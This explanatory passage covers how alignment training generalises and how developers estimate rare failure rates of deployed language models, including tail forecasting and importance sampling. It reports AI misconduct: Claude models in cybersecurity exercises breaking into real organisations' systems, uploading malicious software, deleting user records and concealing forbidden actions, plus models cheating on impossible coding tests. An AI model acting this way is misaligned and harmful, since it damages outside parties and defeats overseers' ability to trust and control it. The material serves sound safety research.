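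The documents a model is trained on first can change what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on conversations. Two models fine-tuned on the same conversations could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. Studying the conversations alone is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from them.

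### Good conduct in one field

OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads from one field to another as bad conduct does. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently by other researchers or teams. Its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The differences were statistically significant for 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses.

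In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary model. This is a large improvement, but the model still cheated too often to be trusted.

The training may also protect a model against later harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a model that had first received the beneficial training fell by 0.08. But the first model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

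### Ten failures that tests can measure

Developers can also address failures one at a time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception, invented claims or compliance with jailbreaks, in an open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again, for up to two days.

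The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the failure in only one kind of test. The highest-scoring methods also reduced all ten failures on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

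The best of these methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human ideas closed 20%. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More importantly, the method needs several good tests of a failure before it can begin, so it can't be used on faults that nobody has thought to measure.

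### What governs how examples generalise

Despite these successes, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has used the newer methods on every model since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey still reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

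The purpose behind an example appears to matter most. Changing the purpose of insecure code made training on it harmless, and OpenAI found something similar with good conduct. A model rewarded for beneficial traits in difficult conversations improved on seven of ten evaluations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten. The topics and the amount of data were the same, so the gain must have come from what the training rewarded.

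The form of training examples also affects what a model learns, even when it seems irrelevant. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. On average, the programming versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions, probably because the test questions look more like requests for advice. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the agent tests improved faster. Such variety makes a model less likely to learn to behave well only in chats.

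These effects depend on the starting model, as the experiments with earlier documents and shared parameters show, so a dataset that worked well for one model may work less well for another. For the pharmacy's chatbot, another ten thousand examples of refusing to double a dose would probably add little. A few hundred conversations that explain why a dose is dangerous, and that include worried parents, accidental overdoses and access to patient records, would help more. The pharmacy chain would then need to test the chatbot on situations unlike those in the conversations.

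## Estimating how often a deployed model will still fail

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot answers 3,000 test questions, all unlike its training conversations, and never gives dangerous advice. It may still harm patients once millions of people use it, so the chain needs to know how high the true failure rate could be even though the test found no failures.

### What a clean test rules out

If the chatbot fails with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of n questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p for which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives

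n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.1% of the time, or up to 100,000 times a day at 100 million uses a day. Showing that it fails at most once a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

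The bound also assumes that the test questions are drawn independently from the questions patients will ask. If the 3,000 questions are 30 questions in 100 wordings each, n may be closer to 30, which would raise the bound to about 10%.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09/100,000,000)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the two million miles a week it was driving in October 2025, Waymo's fleet would take a little over two and a half years.

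A clean record of that length gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, since the relative error of a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k at 95% confidence. At the death rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, since an update can introduce a new fault, as one did with Waymo's cars and school buses.

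### Forecasting from near misses

A test that finds no failures can still provide information about how likely a model is to fail. Chatbots usually choose their words at random, according to probabilities that the model computes, so a question that gets a safe answer today could get a dangerous one on the ten-thousandth try. Among questions that got safe answers in a test, some are much more likely than others to get a dangerous answer if asked again.

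In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. Their method has five steps.

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the deployment queries. For each one, estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sampling many outputs, or computing the probability of one specific bad output directly from the model's token probabilities.
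2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to forecast record floods, gives reasons to expect a line like this in the tail of many distributions.
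5. Extend the line. The worst of n deployment queries should lie near the point where S = 1/n, so its score is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and its probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a sixth again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.2 and then 3.5. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the bad output about once in 3,000 tries.

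Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

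Researchers have also forecast the chance that at least one output in a whole deployment would be bad. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to fail. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing give a 63% chance of at least one failure. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Errors of this size may be acceptable in a warning, though not in a measurement. A developer who learns that a failure will probably appear between the first million uses and the first hundred million still has reason to fix it before release. However, the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand. Using a test of 1,000 queries to forecast one day of failures in a chatbot with 100 million daily uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries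 were in the test.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The first step of that method takes a lot of compute if each query needs thousands of sampled outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed why a few samples aren't enough. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. For each model, the table compares the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model gave its single most likely response with the share that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

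| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the difference. If p(x) is the original model's probability of answer x, q(x) is the unsafe version's, and h(x) is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, then

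probability of harm = average of h(x)·p(x)/q(x) over answers from the unsafe version

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers. If each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, each counts as a thousandth of an answer, and the estimated rate for the original is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original directly 500 times would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers. In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

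The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have learned very little about the risk.

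They could still forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings from a random 30% of all the rewordings. That test was fairly easy because both parts of the split contained rewordings of the same request. A similar problem arises when segments of one person's brain recording are in both the training and test sets.

A developer who has just fine-tuned a model to stop a particular failure has another option. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, run the fine-tuning backwards until the failure is common, measure it there, and extrapolate back. If M is the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it, they choose each token u with probability

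p_α(u) ∝ p_M(u)·[p_M(u)/p_N(u)]^α

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 exaggerate whatever fine-tuning removed. If fine-tuning halved the odds of an unsafe token relative to a safe one, α = 3 makes those odds eight times what they were in the original model.

The logarithm of the failure rate often changes nearly linearly with α, so the method needs one measured rate and a slope. Because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, the slope is the average, over the sampled failures, of the rate at which each failure's log probability changes with α. A single batch of outputs is therefore enough to estimate both the failure rate and the slope.

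In the main example, a model is supposed to write secure code for comparing passwords or similar secrets, and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps from that point, so with a slope of 1.5 its failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. Because the extrapolation is so long, a slope only 10% steeper would more than halve the estimate.

Of 41 estimated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting. Each estimate needed about a thousand labelled outputs, while direct counting can need hundreds of thousands. The worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. Importance sampling from the same outputs was sometimes much less accurate when a failure could take several forms, because the exaggerated model hardly ever wrote the form that mattered. In one case, its estimate was about 1%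 of the true rate. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters and short pieces of code.

Importance sampling also needs a good unsafe model to sample from. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model. The method generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how they seem to be developing. It then copies answers from rare groups and discards some from common ones, adjusting each answer's probability weight so that each group's total stays the same. For example, one unfinished answer with a weight of 1% might become ten copies with a weight of 0.1% each.

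Such estimates are unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes them very noisy. In a test with a failure probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and two others were worse. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself. The main practical advantage is that developers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of a failure.

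For a catastrophic failure, an estimate ten times too high is probably safer than one ten times too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Some methods often found no examples and estimated the probability as exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. The overestimating method did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, but a less biased method usually did better when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates equally.

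### When models attacked real systems

All these methods assume that the queries in deployment will be like those in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the queries to later work. If deployment contains a kind of situation that the test lacks, even a very precise estimate of the failure rate can be far too low, because it leaves out failures in that situation.

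Anthropic had such a gap in its tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September, it published a detailed assessment and added a fourth incident. In each case, a model was doing an exercise that involved breaking into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. It had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

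Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted some of them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop when its target became unreachable, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going, and the model broke into a third party's machine. An unreleased research model also broke into a third party's system.

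Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Running ten times as many of the existing tests would have tightened the 3/n bound only for situations the company already covered.

The failure rate also depended heavily on small details of the situation, so no single figure is the model's failure rate. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in the incident, it acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

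The company later built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic acknowledges that these rates are hard to convert into a forecast. An automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The forecast also depends on how often such situations arise, which nobody knows. At a 30% failure rate, a situation that arises once in a million tasks causes 0.3 failures per million tasks, while one that arises once in a thousand causes 300.

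According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access deliberately rather than by mistake.

### Failures that change from run to run

A single recorded run, good or bad, can be a poor guide to what a model usually does. In one run, the research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

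How to look for failures depends on whether they are erratic or systematic. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. Agent A always completes the same 80% and fails the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. On a randomly chosen task, A has an 80% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and B has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Running each task once reveals all of A's failures, so a company can avoid giving it those tasks. B can fail at any task, though running a task several times and comparing the results may help.

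*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) splits models' error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. It measures the share of error due to variance, which it calls "incoherence". On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 30% of the time, the squared error is 0.7. Bias accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 and variance for 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so incoherence is 30%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of zero.

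The models' failures became more incoherent as they spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable systems' failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems plausible for long, difficult tasks, but bias can still be harmful when variance accounts for a large share of the error. Mythos 5's 82% in the simulated exercise, for example, is a fairly consistent failure.

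Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency between runs in the agent tests described at the start. Testing each task once therefore gives a fair estimate of average accuracy but does not show how often the agent will fail a user who depends on it every day.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

A company can also argue that its models are safe without estimating a failure rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on evidence including experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, and tests of the current models. It concludes that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The report lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company thinks, or their tendencies may change suddenly as they become larger.

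METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

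That last doubt is the most serious, because passing a test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes 5% of the time, a pass divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 19. If a dangerous model passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers those odds by only about 5%, however many questions the test contains.

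The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test means that training improved the model or taught it to do well on the test.

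### What developers can promise instead

Developers who can't show that failures are rare enough can still make more limited promises. For example, the certificate for selective predictors described earlier limits the error rate among the answers that a system is confident enough to give. If experts check 300 independent answers of this kind and all are correct, then by the rule of three, the error rate is certified to be at most about 1%. This certificate can fail when requests change, and it covers only the average error rate, so the errors could all involve patients with failing kidneys.

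A developer can also promise to release the system gradually and stop if something goes wrong. After n uses without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so expanding to 10n further uses should cause at most about 30 failures. A staged release limits the damage at each stage and tests the system on real queries. But the people in the first stages bear the risk, and there is little protection against a failure so severe that one is too many. The approach also works only if the developer notices the failures. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update even though a trial with a small share of users had looked good.

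After full release, experts can continue monitoring the model by labelling a random sample of each day's cases. This is the most direct way to discover that the right answers have changed, but it takes many labels to detect rare failures. By the rule of three, if one use in 100,000 fails, a developer needs about 300,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 1,000 labels a day that takes 300 days, during which a chatbot with 100 million uses a day would fail 300,000 times. Checking suspicious cases first is much more efficient if the failures look suspicious.

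Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that anyone can check. For a machine that dispenses pills, the specification might be that no patient receives more than the daily limit. The world model would describe the patient's kidney function, earlier doses and the machine itself. The verifier would prove that the limit holds whatever the software does within that model, or that the chance of exceeding it is below some bound.

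Such a proof could cover billions of untested cases, which sampling cannot do. It is most convincing for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already understand well. But the guarantee holds only as far as the world model is accurate. If a patient also gets pills from another pharmacy, the machine can meet its specification and still contribute to an overdose. Writing an accurate model of everything a general chatbot might affect is far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help build one, but people would still have to check the assumptions. A proof that Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises could not harm outsiders might have been logically flawless and still rested on the assumption that the models had no internet access.
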